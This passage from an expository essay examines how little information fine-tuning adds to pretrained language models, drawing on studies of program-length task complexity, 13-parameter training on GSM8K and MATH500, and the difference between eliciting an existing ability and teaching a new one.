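A fine-tuning set that added very little information could still have taught the model something. Someone who can divide but has never seen Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers can learn it from one instruction: divide the larger number by the smaller, replace the larger with the remainder, and repeat until the remainder is zero. The instruction takes about 120 bytes as plain text, and the person can now solve problems they couldn't solve before.

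The instruction is short because the person already understands division. The method can fairly be called new, even though most of the ability was there beforehand. s1's base model may have been in a similar position. It could already do the algebra, and the traces may have added a procedure for deciding when to check a result and when to try another approach. That procedure could fit into a few kilobytes, so we can't tell from its size whether the model already had it.

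A few bits can also be enough to select something the model already knows. Donoway and colleagues describe a learner choosing between many possible rules. If it considers 1,024 rules equally likely and only one of them predicts the answer "yes" to some question, seeing "yes" eliminates the other 1,023. The learner had given that answer a probability of 1 in 1,024, so a single word carried ten bits. (Their paper also states that a label can on average reveal more about the rule than the label's own uncertainty, which is mathematically impossible. One label can be worth many bits only when it is very unexpected.)

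A better test for latent ability would be to look for it before training, for example by checking whether the base model ever produces a correct solution in many attempts. Muennighoff and colleagues gave their base model 64 attempts per question, but this doesn't settle whether the ability was there, because they scored only the most common answer and so would miss a correct solution that appeared once or twice.

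### Measuring how much fine-tuning has to add

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 go beyond the size of the training set and measure how little information is enough. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, ask for the shortest computer program that reaches a given score on a task when it has free access to a model's weights:

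complexity of a task at score δ, given a model = length of the shortest program that scores at least δ

The superficial alignment hypothesis then becomes the claim that, with a pretrained model, short programs are enough for many tasks that would otherwise need very long ones. Vergara-Browne and colleagues measure how the score rises with program length instead of setting a length below which a change counts as superficial, because they see no principled way to choose one.

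Nobody can compute the shortest program, so the experiments use three kinds of short program: those containing a compressed prompt, compressed training examples, or a small set of additional weights. The prompts and examples are compressed using the model's own predictions, as in Alice's messages to Bob. Prompts gave the best results at the shortest program lengths, training examples at medium lengths, and additional weights at the longest.

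On GSM8K, the three pretrained models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% without adaptation. A program of 4,358 bits, or 545 bytes, brought the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 to 72.2%. A 151-kilobyte program brought it to 78.4%, and much longer programs did not improve the score substantially. A randomly initialised 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 never scored above 1.1%, so pretraining supplied most of what the task requires.

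These results support both sides. Half a kilobyte is much less than even the short responses in the estimate above could contain, which supports the idea that the model mostly had the ability before fine-tuning. But 450 kilobytes would then be more than enough to hold everything fine-tuning added on this task, so we can infer little from the capacity of a set like s1K about how much of it the model used.

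The last few points of accuracy seemed to need far more. The 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 needed 5 million bits (about 625 kilobytes) to reach its best GSM8K score, and the 3-billion-parameter SmolLM3 needed 50 billion bits (about 6.2 gigabytes). After the developers' post-training, going beyond about 1.25 kilobytes made little difference to either model. Vergara-Browne and colleagues take this to mean that post-training makes existing abilities much easier to reach. However, both models had seen GSM8K's training problems in post-training, which could explain part of the effect.

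The 6.2 gigabytes are almost certainly a large overestimate. That is about the size of SmolLM3's weights at 16 bits each. Vergara-Browne and colleagues put the compressed GSM8K training data at 30 million bits, under 4 megabytes, and a program could contain that data and repeat the training. They use the same reasoning against earlier work that compressed a fine-tuned model's weight changes to one bit per weight. For a 3-billion-parameter model, one bit per weight is still a hundred times the size of the data that caused the changes.

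A second approach is to train as few parameters as possible. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) adapted Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by training only a handful of values and using fixed random matrices to spread them across the whole network. They compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning on GSM8K.

| Trained parameters | Reinforcement learning | Supervised fine-tuning |
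|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76% | 76% |
| 13 (26 bytes) | 91% | 83% |
| 120 | 95% | 84% |

The 13 trained parameters take up 26 bytes, too few to store even the sentence describing Euclid's method, which strongly suggests that the model already had the ability. The gain may be smaller than it looks, though. In another table in the same paper, which uses a baseline from a different group, the untrained model scores 88.2% and the 13-parameter version 91.8%.

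Harder tests show a similar pattern. When Morris and colleagues trained Qwen on difficult competition problems, updating 13 parameters raised its MATH500 score from 64.6% to 74.6%, while full training raised it to 78.2%. Across six tests, updating 13 parameters produced about two thirds of the average gain from full training, and updating 196 produced 87%. Llama models improved much less with such small updates, possibly because Qwen had seen similar problems in pretraining.

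Supervised fine-tuning needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger than reinforcement learning to reach the same performance. Morris and colleagues argue that this is because nothing in a demonstration marks which parts matter, so the model has to store both useful steps and irrelevant details. In reinforcement learning, the reward separates what leads to correct answers from the rest, which averages out over many attempts. If this is right, most of the information a model takes from a long trace may be unrelated to the skill. They also suggest that a model may need only a change of style to solve these problems, particularly a tendency to write longer answers.

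*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) found that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to half of the gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one. Recovering 95% took thousands to tens of thousands of parameters, which is still a tiny fraction of the billions in the model but far more than were needed to recover half.

None of these experiments includes a skill the model definitely lacked, so they give no measurement of teaching for comparison. *Bits That Count* (2026) makes that comparison by measuring excess description length in models with and without relevant prior knowledge. It finds that bringing out an existing ability takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching a new one, sometimes only a few bits from a single example. Donoway and colleagues preview similar experiments in which they first taught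 a model multiplication in one notation. Learning a related task afterwards took 10 to 100 times less information.

Donoway and colleagues also report that each additional example adds less than the one before when the model already has the ability, but that the amount absorbed per example can rise at first when the ability is new. The rise occurs because the model has to learn several pieces before any of them helps with new problems. Learning an output format can hide this pattern, so they recommend measuring only the answer tokens. That advice is hard to apply to reasoning traces, where the habit of checking a step might count as format or as part of the skill.

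Their third sign is the point at which training a small set of additional weights starts to do worse than full fine-tuning. This happens at roughly 0.01 to 0.1 bits per trained parameter for an existing ability and above 1 bit for a new one. The size of s1K alone isn't enough to classify it this way. Its 3.6 million bits come to about 0.0001 bits for each of the 32 billion weights that Muennighoff and colleagues trained, but any small set would give a tiny figure when every weight is trainable. To classify it, someone would have to train on s1K with smaller and smaller sets of additional weights and find the size at which the AIME gains disappear. These studies didn't do that, and most of their detailed measurements come from school arithmetic, where a model has far less to learn than it does for olympiad problems.
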